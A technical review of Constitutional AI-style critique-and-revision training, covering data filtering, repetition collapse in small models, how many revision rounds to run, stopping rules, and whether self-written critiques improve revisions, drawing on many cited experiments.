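Bai and colleagues describe no step for removing bad revisions, though they knew that many critiques were inaccurate. They may not have needed one, since they had a million examples from a 52-billion-parameter model. But evidence from other tasks suggests that a small share of bad revisions can do considerable harm to the trained model.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 41% of the puzzles on its first try. Training on 6,500 of its own revisions raised this to 53%, and training instead on only the 5,900 that reached a correct answer raised it to 63%. A program can check a Countdown answer but not whether a refusal was thoughtful, so developers who filter alignment data have to rely on a judge model or on rules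 about the surface of the text. Khursheed and colleagues, for instance, kept only the examples whose answer and reasoning were both consistent with the constitution.

Banerjee and colleagues relied mostly on surface rules. They discarded conversations of unusual length and any text that contained the same five-word sequence more than twice. They also treated any five-word sequence found in over 5% of the texts as boilerplate and discarded every text that contained it. These rules, along with the removal of a few tied comparisons, cut their helpfulness data from 214,528 conversations to 105,128. The boilerplate rule would need adjusting for a set of revisions, because good refusals share much of their wording, and a sequence like "I strongly advise against it" could easily exceed the 5% threshold.

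Generating more data did not solve the problem in their experiments. When they trained Olmo-3-7B on the largest amount of model-generated data they tried, about 98,000 examples by their cost figures, its win rate against reference answers fell from 0.876 to 0.794, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. They suspect that new examples from a single small generator add less and less information, and that continued training on them can eventually do harm. Their training included a preference stage after SFT, so the drop may not come from SFT alone.

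### Repeated emojis and endless goodbyes

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) gives the clearest example of bad revisions causing visible problems. Zhang ran both stages of the method on Llama 3-8B, which is much smaller than Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. Zhang first trained the model to follow instructions on a general dataset, then had it draft, critique and revise answers to Anthropic's red-team prompts. This produced 11,000 conversations, and Zhang fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of them. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, GPT-4o chose the more harmless one in each pair, and Zhang trained on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the preferred and rejected answers and so needs no separate preference model.

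After DPO, the final model gave harmful help on 42% of a set of harmful requests, down from 71% for the instruction-tuned model that Zhang started from. Its average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. These comparisons don't show how much of either change came from SFT on the revisions, and some of the gain in safety may have come from GPT-4o, which picked the preferred answers.

Most of the lost helpfulness was in the second turn of the MT-Bench conversations, where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a drop from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first turn. Zhang attributes the loss to the model declining toxic questions, but MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing and math. Two other causes seem more likely. The SFT data, as Zhang describes it, contained only revisions, without the helpful answers that Bai and colleagues mixed in. The final model also had trouble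 ending its answers, and an overlong first answer stays in the context during the second turn.

In one of Zhang's examples, the model thanks the user for using the chatbot, wishes them a great day with a smiley, invites further questions, and then keeps repeating variations of these lines. Zhang attributed this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. In Zhang's account, the model learned to repeat emojis and then began repeating whole sentences too, while a larger model would have distinguished emojis from meaningful text.

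The first part of this explanation, that repetition in the data causes repetition in the output, has support elsewhere. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured repetition as

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences}}.$$

Rep-2 is the share of two-word sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one. The phrase "have a great day have a great day" has three repeats among its seven sequences, so its rep-2 is about 43%. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose output had a rep-2 of 47.8% beforehand. Fine-tuning on a dataset of instructions and answers with a rep-2 of 5.5% lowered this to 15.1%, while fine-tuning on a dataset built from Wikipedia text with a rep-2 of 10.3% raised it to 54.1%. The two datasets also differed in other ways, including subject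 matter, but models they trained on more and less repetitive portions of the same dataset followed the same pattern.

The evidence on model size is more mixed. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason at length before answering on math competition problems. At low temperature, where a model nearly always picks its most probable next token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got stuck in a loop in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. Small models trained on a larger model's answers looped far more than the larger model did, so a small model can loop even when its training text rarely does. Once a loop starts, each repetition raises the probability the model gives to another. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping. Zhang does not report the temperature, which could have made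 a large difference.

On the other hand, Li and colleagues found that the benefit of size had mostly leveled off by 6.7 billion parameters, smaller than Zhang's model. Hugging Face's 7-billion-parameter model also became more helpful after training on revisions. Zhang tested only one model size, so the experiment does not establish that self-improvement emerges only in large models. Noisy data is the better-supported explanation, and a small model may produce more of it.

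In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a model fine-tuned on synthetic financial summaries repeated the same sentence pattern up to the length limit on all 27 synthetic test inputs, which closely resembled its training data. It rarely did so on real documents. A model trained on revisions might likewise repeat itself mainly on red-team prompts, so a developer who tested only ordinary questions might not notice.

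### Cleaning the data at two points

One way to prevent repetitive loops is to keep them out of the training data. NVIDIA's tutorial applies a repetition penalty while the model writes its critiques and revisions, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty is probably necessary because the tutorial also has the model always choose the most probable token, which encourages loops. Bai and colleagues instead sampled at temperature 1.

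Zhang had proposed having a stronger model clean the revisions, and tried it in a later Stanford course project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. Zhang instructed GPT-4o-mini to keep only one copy of repeated sentences and sign-offs in each answer, remove emojis and stray foreign characters, and delete a final sentence that broke off midway. Zhang also told it not to add anything or make an answer more or less willing to help. The rule about willingness matters because a cleaner that softened refusals would change what the model learns about harm, and the constitution would not show the change.

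Zhang cleaned the data twice, first the revisions before SFT and then the pairs of answers that the fine-tuned model wrote for DPO. The second pass was there because a small model can still produce some repetition after training on clean text, and DPO could then reinforce it. GPT-4o judged the pairs only after this second pass, which left 9,844 pairs for training.

Zhang presents the run as stable and free of collapse, but the only evidence is training curves. The SFT loss fell smoothly from 2.06 to 1.73. During DPO, the share of pairs in which the model favored the preferred answer over the rejected one rose from 32% to 68%. The model's uncertainty about its next token fell only slightly, whereas it would fall sharply in a model stuck in loops. None of these numbers measures whether the finished model repeats itself. The falling loss is especially weak evidence because repeated text is easy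 to predict, so a model can reach a low loss by learning to repeat. Zhang also notes that the DPO curves match the healthy part of the curves from the earlier run, which ended in collapse.

The project had no comparison run on uncleaned data with the same settings. Zhang prepared tests of helpfulness, safety and repetition, including a measure of the share of answers that end by repeating an earlier sentence, but did not run them on the finished models.

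## How many rounds of revision to run

Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on every red-team prompt and did not explain why they chose four. Zhang ran one round when replicating the method on Llama 3-8B. Each extra round with a critique adds two generations per prompt and may make a good answer worse.

### Preference scores over four rounds

Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and each successive revision on a set of red-team prompts, using three 52-billion-parameter preference models trained only on human comparisons. One model learned from harmlessness comparisons, one from helpfulness comparisons and one from both. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every round, but the helpfulness score fell.

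The fall in helpfulness scores is less worrying than it sounds. A preference model trained only on helpfulness gives higher scores to responses that do what the user asks. Red-team prompts ask for something harmful, so a reasoned refusal should score lower. The test included no ordinary requests, so it can't show whether extra rounds make a model less useful in general.

The rise in preference scores is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues warn that these scores become less calibrated at higher values and that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". With calibrated scores, people would choose an answer with a one-point lead about 73% of the time. If calibration fails at high scores, a one-point gain between the third and fourth rounds may reflect a difference people would barely notice, even if the same gain between the draft and the first revision is real.

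The human red-team comparisons may be the cause. They contained few good refusals and probably rewarded evasive ones. A preference model trained on them had little basis for ranking good refusals, and revisions could have kept scoring higher as they grew vaguer with each round.

In the samples the researchers read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions sometimes helped further, but the improvement was less obvious.

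A better test would be to train models on different numbers of rounds and compare how they behave. Bai and colleagues did train such a series, SL-CAI-1 to SL-CAI-4, each numbered by the last round of revisions in its training data, but they give no separate results for the four. In their main comparisons they label the model only SL-CAI, presumably meaning the version trained on all four rounds.

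Separate results would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the series changes the amount of data along with the number of rounds. With the helpfulness examples fixed, revisions would make up 40% of the training set for SL-CAI-1 and 73% for SL-CAI-4. Training on every round would also make the differences between models smaller. If each round after the first improved the revisions by 0.2 points, the fourth revision would be 0.6 points better than the first, but the average of all four, which the model learns to imitate, would be only 0.3 points better.

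### The grocery-store answer, round by round

The paper's full four-round example begins with a user asking how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. In the draft, the helpful-only model recommends going when the store is busy, taking small items such as candy and batteries, and avoiding anything with a security tag.

The model's first critique is that the response gives practical advice on committing a crime. It also includes a strained point about how thefts of cheap items hurt lower-income communities. The first revision replaces all of the advice with a statement that stealing is unethical and illegal, and it suggests assistance programs or food banks if the user is having trouble affording groceries.

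In its second critique, the model calls this answer "perfect" and lists its merits. The code prompts it for a revision anyway, so the model changes "against the law" to "illegal" and adds that the programs could help cover the cost of groceries.

In the third critique, the model writes that the assistant should point out that theft is illegal, which the answer already does, and should discourage the user more strongly. The revision adds that theft would harm the user and others, and ends by asking the user not to commit a crime.

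The fourth critique, about young children, leads the model to remove every mention of the law. The model also replaces its strong advice against theft with a general closing remark about treating others ethically and respectfully.

The first round removed all of the harmful content. The second made only cosmetic changes, the third responded partly to a fault that wasn't there, and the fourth deleted a reason that a would-be thief might care about. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it fits the researchers' report that revisions after the first made only minor improvements in their samples.

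### Repaired answers and spoiled answers

Whether another round helps depends on how many answers are already good. Let $p$ be the share of good answers before the round, $r$ the chance that the round repairs a bad answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a good one. The share of good answers then changes by

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,s.$$

The same model, following the same instructions, can greatly improve a set of answers in the first round of revision and make it somewhat worse in the second. If only 10% of a helpful-only model's drafts on red-team prompts are acceptable, revision helps even if it is several times likelier to spoil a good answer than to fix a bad one. If the first round raises the share of good answers to 90%, a second round helps only if the chance of spoiling a good answer is less than a ninth of the chance of fixing a bad one.

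Revision often spoils correct answers on tasks where researchers can check them. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026, from Nokia Bell Labs; not the Zhang who ran the Llama 3-8B replication) tested 29 open-weight models on revising their own answers without new information. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.5 points even though it turned 19.1% of the initially correct answers into wrong ones. The wording of the revision request also changed the balance between corrected and spoiled answers.

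*SEPAL* (2026) describes a system where models revise their answers after reading a critic's comments. The first round raised average accuracy from 72.59% to 75.91%, about 89% of the total gain after four rounds. It corrected 6.50% of all answers and turned 3.19% from right to wrong. By the fourth round, these figures had grown to 7.79% and 4.07%. Over the last three rounds, new errors canceled out more than two thirds of the new corrections. The later rounds raised accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions but lowered it on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

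These questions all have a right answer, whereas a refusal can be better or worse. The evidence on open-ended text is more limited but similar. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) tracked a score for the overall quality of a model's answers, which rose over the first few feedback loops and leveled off after about three.

Extra rounds can also make an answer less focused. *GIER* (2025) tracked a self-refinement method over five rounds. On a task of citing evidence for scientific claims, the share of relevant evidence that the model found rose by 8.3%, 5.4%, 1.7% and 0.1% in the first four rounds, then fell by 0.9% in the fifth. On questions about privacy policies, the model kept finding more of the relevant sentences, but also more irrelevant ones.

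One reason for the plateau is that a model revising alone gets no new information. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems, with up to five turns each. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over the five turns and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which requirements its answers had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. Stronger models may find more of their own faults, but the gap is large.

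A written principle helps the model less than a list of the answer's actual faults but more than no feedback, because it describes a kind of fault without identifying whether the answer has it. A second round should therefore be most useful when it uses a principle that the first did not cover. The 2022 Constitutional AI loop drew a new principle each round, but its sixteen principles overlapped so much that a second draw probably added little.

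### A demanding constitution and an easy one

Bell and colleagues compared one round of revision with many in their Reflect experiments. They ran GPT-4.1-mini under two constitutions, one with the twelve unusual principles described earlier, such as including postcolonial critiques, and one that covered only honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the model had already learned in training. In every condition the model wrote its draft with the constitution in the prompt. Reflect then revised only the drafts that failed the model's own scoring. The adapted Self-Refine ran either for one cycle or until it met its stopping condition.

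| Procedure | Demanding: tokens | Demanding: violations | Easy: tokens | Easy: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 742 | 7.72% | 159 | 0.27% |
| Reflect, one round | 3,717 (5.0×) | 3.45% | 591 (3.7×) | 0.20% |
| Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 (9.8×) | 1.84% | 4,502 (28.2×) | 0.60% |
| Self-Refine, full | 20,744 (28.0×) | 1.40% | 9,267 (58.2×) | 0.53% |

On the demanding constitution, each step down the table reduced violations but took many more tokens per percentage point than the step before. Reflect removed about 1.4 percentage points of violations per thousand tokens used beyond the draft. The full Self-Refine run removed about 0.03 points per thousand tokens used beyond a single cycle. Only the comparison between the full run and a single cycle isolates the number of rounds, because Reflect and Self-Refine also differ in their prompts and worked examples.

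A GPT-4.1 judge measured the violation rates, and Bell and colleagues think it probably favors answers that explicitly list every principle. An answer that a model has rewritten several times to cover twelve principles may therefore score better without being better. In one of their examples, a user asks how to cause psychological harm through online trolling. The draft already declines, but the model gives it a 1 for gentle humor, so it adds a joke comparing a troll to a dinner guest who juggles knives.

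On the easy constitution, Self-Refine left roughly twice as many violations as the draft. If this test used 500 prompts, like the paper's main experiments, the judge made 1,500 judgments and found 4 violations in the drafts, 9 after one cycle of Self-Refine and 8 after the full run. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the result is weak evidence that revision did harm. It is better evidence that using 58 times as many tokens brought no improvement.

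There was little to gain from revision because the drafts already passed 99.7% of the judgments. The formula above shows that even a method that repaired every violation would do net harm if it turned more than about one in 370 passes into violations. On the demanding constitution, the same method could do this to up to one in 12 passes without doing net harm.

A second round could be worth running when drafts are weaker. Under the demanding constitution, Claude 3.5 Haiku's drafts broke principles 47.3% of the time. One round of Reflect cut this to 13.3%, still well above the rate in GPT-4.1-mini's unrevised drafts. Bell and colleagues did not run a second round.

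### What the extra rounds cost

A loop with $n$ rounds needs one draft, $n$ critiques and $n$ revisions, or $1 + 2n$ generations per prompt. Four rounds take nine generations, or five if the model revises without writing critiques. For the 182,831 red-team prompts from 2022, four rounds with critiques take about 1.65 million generations, compared with about 550,000 for one round. The rounds must run in sequence because each revision is the next round's draft.

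Nine generations are enough for four rounds of revision on one prompt or one round on each of three prompts. Three prompts with one revision each are probably the better choice unless prompts are scarce, and Bai and colleagues could generate prompts with a model. Four rounds on one prompt yield four training examples instead of three, but in the grocery-store case the first two revisions are nearly identical, so the second would teach the model almost nothing new. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also reports that when a model repeatedly revised its own answers to a set of test questions, the gain leveled off immediately. It recommends using the computation for independent samples or outside checks instead.

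A developer can also put more information into a single round. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) first used a model to sort each of 1,000 adversarial prompts into one or more of five categories of crime, such as fraud or discrimination. It then ran one critique and one revision with the relevant articles of the French penal code in the context. The comparison was the 2022 loop, run for four rounds with randomly drawn principles. GPT-5 judged the results. Harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 62.3% to 14.5% after the four rounds and to 3.6% after the single round with the penal code. For Mistral 7B they fell from 80.6% to 29.5% and 21.8%, respectively. The four rounds took two to three times as long as the single round.

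Other differences between the methods confound this comparison of legal text with random principles. The legal method's revision prompt was much longer and forbade harmful content even in fiction. This ban may matter a great deal for adversarial prompts, since many of them hide a request inside a story. Delage and colleagues also excluded prompts that fit none of their five categories, where their method does not apply. Still, the result shows that one round with targeted guidance can beat four rounds with randomly drawn principles.

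### Rules for stopping

A fixed number of rounds gives good answers as much revision as bad ones. The simplest alternative is to let the model decide whether to revise. In Reflect, it decides by scoring its answer before any revision, and in the adapted Self-Refine, it ends every critique with a yes-or-no line on whether the answer needs revising. Both methods have the weakness that the model judges its own answer. *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate judge model, which either allows a chatbot's mental-health support reply or sends it back for revision. Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues based the judge's thresholds on transcripts of human counseling sessions that trained annotators had rated, so the standard for a good enough reply comes from outside the model.

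Zhang's study from Nokia Bell Labs compared keeping every draft, accepting every revision, and using signals from the first answer to decide whether to revise. A learned rule for deciding helped in some settings, but keeping every draft or accepting every revision did better in others, as the formula predicts. When nearly all drafts are bad, as with a helpful-only model on red-team prompts, checking whether to revise before the first round saves little and may let harmful drafts through. The check is more useful before the second round, when most answers are fine.

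Another approach is to stop when the text stops changing. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. They measured the change in each round as the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer version. At the default temperature it followed

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.007,$$

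where $t = 0$ is the first revision. Each round changed about 40% as much as the one before, down to a floor of 0.7%. They propose stopping when two rounds in a row change less than 2% of the characters and less than 3% of the word count. By that measure the abstracts settled after 2.4 rounds on average, or 1.4 at temperature 0.

Because a text can stop changing without being good, Wu and colleagues also asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare versions of ten abstracts. It chose the tenth version over both the original and the first revision every time. This supports running a second round more than a tenth, because the abstracts came from the temperature 0 runs, where the text typically stopped changing after two or three rounds. The tenth version was therefore mostly the same as the second or third.

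The rule would need adjusting for a critique-and-revision loop. In the grocery-store example, the nearly pointless second revision adds a phrase that makes up about 14% of the short answer, far above the 2% limit. Also, the model in Wu's experiment received the same instruction every time, whereas a loop that draws a new principle each round keeps changing the text in new ways, so the text may never settle.

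Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat the decision as a trade between quality and cost. Let $x$ be the answer's current score between 0 and 1, $\beta$ the value of a perfect score, $c$ the cost of a round and $x'$ the score after it. The value of having score $x$ after $k$ rounds is

$$V_k(x) = \max\{\beta x,\; -c + \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}(x')]\}.$$

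The developer should stop revising when another round would cost at least as much as the expected improvement is worth. Because better answers have less room to improve, this means revising answers that score below a threshold and stopping once they score above it. For example, if a round costs one cent, the average for Claude Haiku 4.5 in tests, and a perfect answer, scored 1, is worth 20 cents, another round is worth running only if it is expected to raise the score by more than 0.05. In experiments on 50 coding tasks, most of the improvement came within three or four rounds, while the cost kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

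Hammar and colleagues' procedure also keeps the best version so far and discards any revision that scores lower. With this rule, the grocery-store loop could have returned the third revision instead of the fourth. But the rule depends on a trustworthy score, which they got by running the code and measuring its speed and memory use. A preference model or an LLM judge would have to score a refusal, and it is likely to be least reliable in the range where the decision to stop is made.

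A developer building a training set can also drop a prompt if the answer still breaks a principle after one or two rounds of revision, which a chatbot answering a live user cannot do. Checking the answer takes one call to a judge model. However, the discarded prompts will tend to be the hard ones, where the model most needs good examples.

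## Whether a written critique improves the revision

Leaving out the critiques would halve the number of model calls after the draft. In a direct revision, the model is given the draft and the revision request and rewrites the answer without critiquing it first. Bai and colleagues tried this in 2022, and later researchers have tested it on poems, code, math and toxic text.

### What a critique could add

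A critique could help the reviser by identifying specific problems in the draft. Writing it could also give the model more computation before it writes a new answer. Even if the revision is no better, the critique leaves a record that people can read.

A critique can give the reviser new information if a person, a stronger model or a specially trained critic writes it, but not if the same model does. In the notation used earlier, a direct revision is a sample from $M(\cdot \mid F, x, y_0, c^{\text{rev}})$, and a critiqued revision adds the critique request and the critique $k$ to the context. When the same model writes $k$, it uses only the prompt, the draft and the request, which the reviser can also read. The reviser could therefore have worked out anything in $k$ on its own, and any gain must come from working it out in writing before revising.

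Writing a critique first could improve the revision, because a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token. A model that revises directly has to determine what is wrong with the draft and how to begin the new answer by the time it produces its first token. If it first writes a hundred-token critique, it can reach these conclusions in steps and build on them.

In the Reflect paper, Bell and colleagues argue that models are better at spotting violations of a principle in their own answers than at avoiding them. That is a good argument for revising drafts, but it doesn't show that the model should write a critique first, since a model that revises without one also has the whole draft in its context.

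### The 2022 comparison

Bai and colleagues generated revisions with and without a written critique, using models of several sizes, and scored them all with one 52-billion-parameter harmlessness preference model. For the smaller models, revisions written after a critique generally scored higher.

Bai and colleagues describe the effect of critiques for larger models in three different ways. In the main text, they write that critiques made no noticeable difference. In the figure caption, they write that revisions with and without critiques performed similarly, "though critiques are always slightly better". Their list of contributions includes the claim that critiques improve harmlessness, with no mention of model size. These accounts are compatible if critiques gave large models a tiny but consistent advantage, which would hardly matter in practice. If the gap were 0.1 points, people would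 choose the critiqued revision about 52.5% of the time, assuming the scores were well calibrated.

The researchers also read samples from the 52-billion-parameter model. Its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. Revisions can improve despite a bad critique because the revision request restates the principle, and most bad answers to red-team prompts need the same repair, which is to refuse the help and explain why. But if bad critiques did so little damage, the critiques probably contributed little to the improvement.

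Bai and colleagues used critiqued revisions for the rest of the paper anyway. They thought critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it uncover subtler harms or unintended consequences, but they did not test either idea. The comparison was also unlikely to show the second benefit, because red-team prompts tend to ask for something plainly harmful.

A more serious limitation is that the scores measure the revised text, not a model trained on it. All the SL-CAI models in the main results were trained on critiqued revisions, so the paper has no model trained on direct revisions to compare them with. Two sets of revisions with the same average score could still produce models that behave differently. For example, overstated critiques might make the revisions slightly preachy, which a preference model that scores only harmlessness might not penalize.

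Saunders and colleagues had run a similar comparison on summaries six months earlier. Revisions written with a critique appeared to beat direct revisions only when the model sampled several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Sampling more critiques helped further, but using the same computation to write several direct revisions and keep the best one seemed to work better. The researchers describe these results as somewhat noisy. Their smallest models gained little from either kind of revision, whereas Bai and colleagues found that critiques helped small models most. Rewriting a faulty summary may be harder for a small model than declining a harmful request.

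### When the critic misses the harm

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, looked more closely at how critiques fail. They used four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and R1-Llama, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse through abliteration, which suppresses a single direction in a model's internal activations. This made them roughly equivalent to the helpful-only model of 2022. Each model then answered 90 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and criticized and rewrote its answers.

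The two Llama-based models removed the most harm, and R1-Llama removed all of it in several of the six categories of request. Gemma and Qwen removed much less. They often failed to notice that an answer was harmful, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Such a critique is worse than none, because it gives the reviser instructions for making a dangerous answer more useful. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but then kept the harmful content and added warnings. R1-Llama sometimes missed the harm and sometimes kept it with added warnings.

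The Qwen model kept some knowledge of harm after abliteration. Its accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgments fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, near the 50% expected from guessing, because it almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. But it still scored 82.1% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, down from 89.8%. Saunders and colleagues had likewise found that models could judge an answer better than they could explain its flaws. Chacón Menke and Phan suggest that better prompts could help the model use its remaining knowledge.

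The differences between the four models are hard to interpret. Abliteration did much more damage to Qwen than to the Llama models, whose scores on the moral test fell by less than a point. Gemma had no system prompt, so its critic, unlike the other three, did not receive the instruction to act as an ethical evaluator.

The study also did not compare these revisions with ones made without a critique. The revision prompt included an instruction to refuse politely if the question was harmful, so some of the successful rewrites might have happened without a critique. Even with that comparison, 90 prompts would have been too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 20 percentage points between the two methods.

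### Self-correction research in 2023

Much of the wider debate goes back to two papers from 2023, which tested models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that newer models have long since surpassed. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that Bell and colleagues later adapted for their Reflect experiments. Madaan's team tested how much the feedback mattered by replacing the model's specific comments with generic ones, or by leaving out the feedback and letting the model keep rewriting.

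| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

On the code task, the model optimized 23.9% of programs before any revision, 24.8% after a rewrite without feedback, 26.0% after a rewrite with generic feedback and 27.5% after a rewrite with specific feedback.

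The generic column is the relevant comparison for a critique-and-revision loop. Madaan and colleagues give "Improve the efficiency of the code" as an example of generic feedback, which is very close to a revision request that tells the model to remove harmful content. A direct revision under a principle therefore already has generic feedback, and a critique can add only the gain from making that feedback specific. That gain was small for code and acronyms but large for sentiment.

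On math problems, the method gained at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so the model usually had nothing to act on. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gains exceeded 5 points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that self-correction could lower accuracy. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On grade-school math, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Some earlier successes had depended on researchers using the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5's math accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the loop was stopped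 this way, but fell slightly when it wasn't.

Huang and colleagues' other objection applies more directly to Constitutional AI. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write text that included 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to include all of them. Revision raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, a single answer covered 81.8%, and revising these answers lowered coverage to 75.1%. The original gain therefore came largely from giving the model the full instructions only at the revision stage.

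In the 2022 loop, the helpful-only model writes its draft without seeing any principle, so part of the improvement from draft to revision comes from showing the model a principle. Comparing critiqued revisions with direct ones mostly avoids this problem because both revisers see a principle, but the critique request sometimes contains wording that the revision request lacks. A fair test would give the direct reviser the text of both requests.

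Huang and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to safety. They thought a model could often tell whether an answer was inappropriate even when it could not find an error in its own reasoning, and they named Constitutional AI among the apparent successes. These papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Self-critique fails when the model cannot recognize the fault, and obvious harm is easier to recognize than a slip in arithmetic. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats the quality of feedback as the main bottleneck in self-critique, because a critic often shares the writer's blind spots.

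### Critiques matched to the draft

Replacing the critique with one that looks just as good but was written for another answer is a better test than removing it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using creative and professional writing, which also has no single right answer. Qwen3-8B wrote drafts for the prompts in the WritingBench test, then revised the same drafts with different kinds of feedback. The original drafts scored 72.33 on average.

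| Feedback given to the reviser | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | +1.49 |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter critic | +2.78 |

The trained critic was another copy of Qwen3-8B, rewarded for critiques that identified a real weakness, that the reviser followed and that improved the intended aspect of the answer. Its critiques improved revisions by 1.81 points compared with no critique. A generic critique added only 0.04 points, and critiques written for other answers made revisions worse than no critique did. So a critique can improve a revision substantially if it is about the draft and the reviser can use it.

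An untrained critic with 15 times as many parameters added only about half a point over no critique. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues found that a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revisions hardly improved. Giving the same critique to a larger reviser helped much more. For a developer with one large model and one small one, this suggests using the large one to revise. The comparison does not include an untrained Qwen3-8B criticizing itself, which would be the closest match to the 2022 loop.

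Results on math problems fit the 2022 finding that critiques help small models more. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models write eight solutions to each problem, refine each solution four times and vote on the answer. They ran the procedure with and without a step in which the model critiqued its solution. Across five sets of problems, the critique added an average of 3.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for math.

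Some of these sets are so small that a 3.3-point gain on one of them means one more problem solved. On the largest set, which has 500 problems, the small model scored 29.4% by voting on unrefined solutions, 55.6% after refinement without critiques and 58.0% after refinement with them. Refinement without critiques therefore produced more than nine tenths of the improvement. The critique also took an extra model call in every round, and Bilal and colleagues did not give the version without critiques extra computation to match.

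In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B revise text to make it less toxic, a task closer to the subject matter of Constitutional AI. The average toxicity score fell from 0.053 to 0.043 after five rounds of instructions to avoid toxic content. Having the model do more computation by reasoning in writing first made no further difference, but feedback from a stronger outside model, which gave it information it lacked, lowered the score to 0.022.

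In the same study, the result was different on ambiguous questions about social groups, where the unbiased answer is that the information is missing. Written reasoning improved Mistral's accuracy over the plain instruction in 10 of 11 categories, including a rise from 87.0% to 99.3% on questions about age. The runs with reasoning took twice as many turns, so the gain may not come from reasoning alone. Still, there is more to work out in writing when a question has a definite answer than when the task is mostly to remove a toxic phrase.

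Liu and colleagues also showed the model two of its own responses and asked it to choose the less toxic one. Its revisions reduced toxicity more often than it chose correctly. Like the 52-billion-parameter model of 2022, it could improve an answer but could not reliably identify what had improved.

Work on the models' internal activations offers an explanation. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that a plain request to be respectful and non-toxic shifts the model's internal representations along interpretable directions. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that such instructions activate moral concepts in the model, and that the gains level off once those concepts stabilize. If a short instruction has this effect, a model can make its revisions less toxic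 without identifying what was wrong with the original.

### Models that reason before rewriting

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. When such a model revises a draft without a separate model call for the critique, it may still critique the draft in its reasoning. So comparisons from 2022 and 2023 don't settle how much a separate critique adds for these models.

The evidence so far is limited. Chacón Menke and Phan credit reasoning for R1-Llama's better results, but that model differs from Llama 3.1 in all of its later training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. On RefineBench, DeepSeek-R1 did not improve over five turns of revising without feedback. Liu and colleagues found that a small reasoning model was no more sensitive to moral differences between its own answers than the other models they tested.

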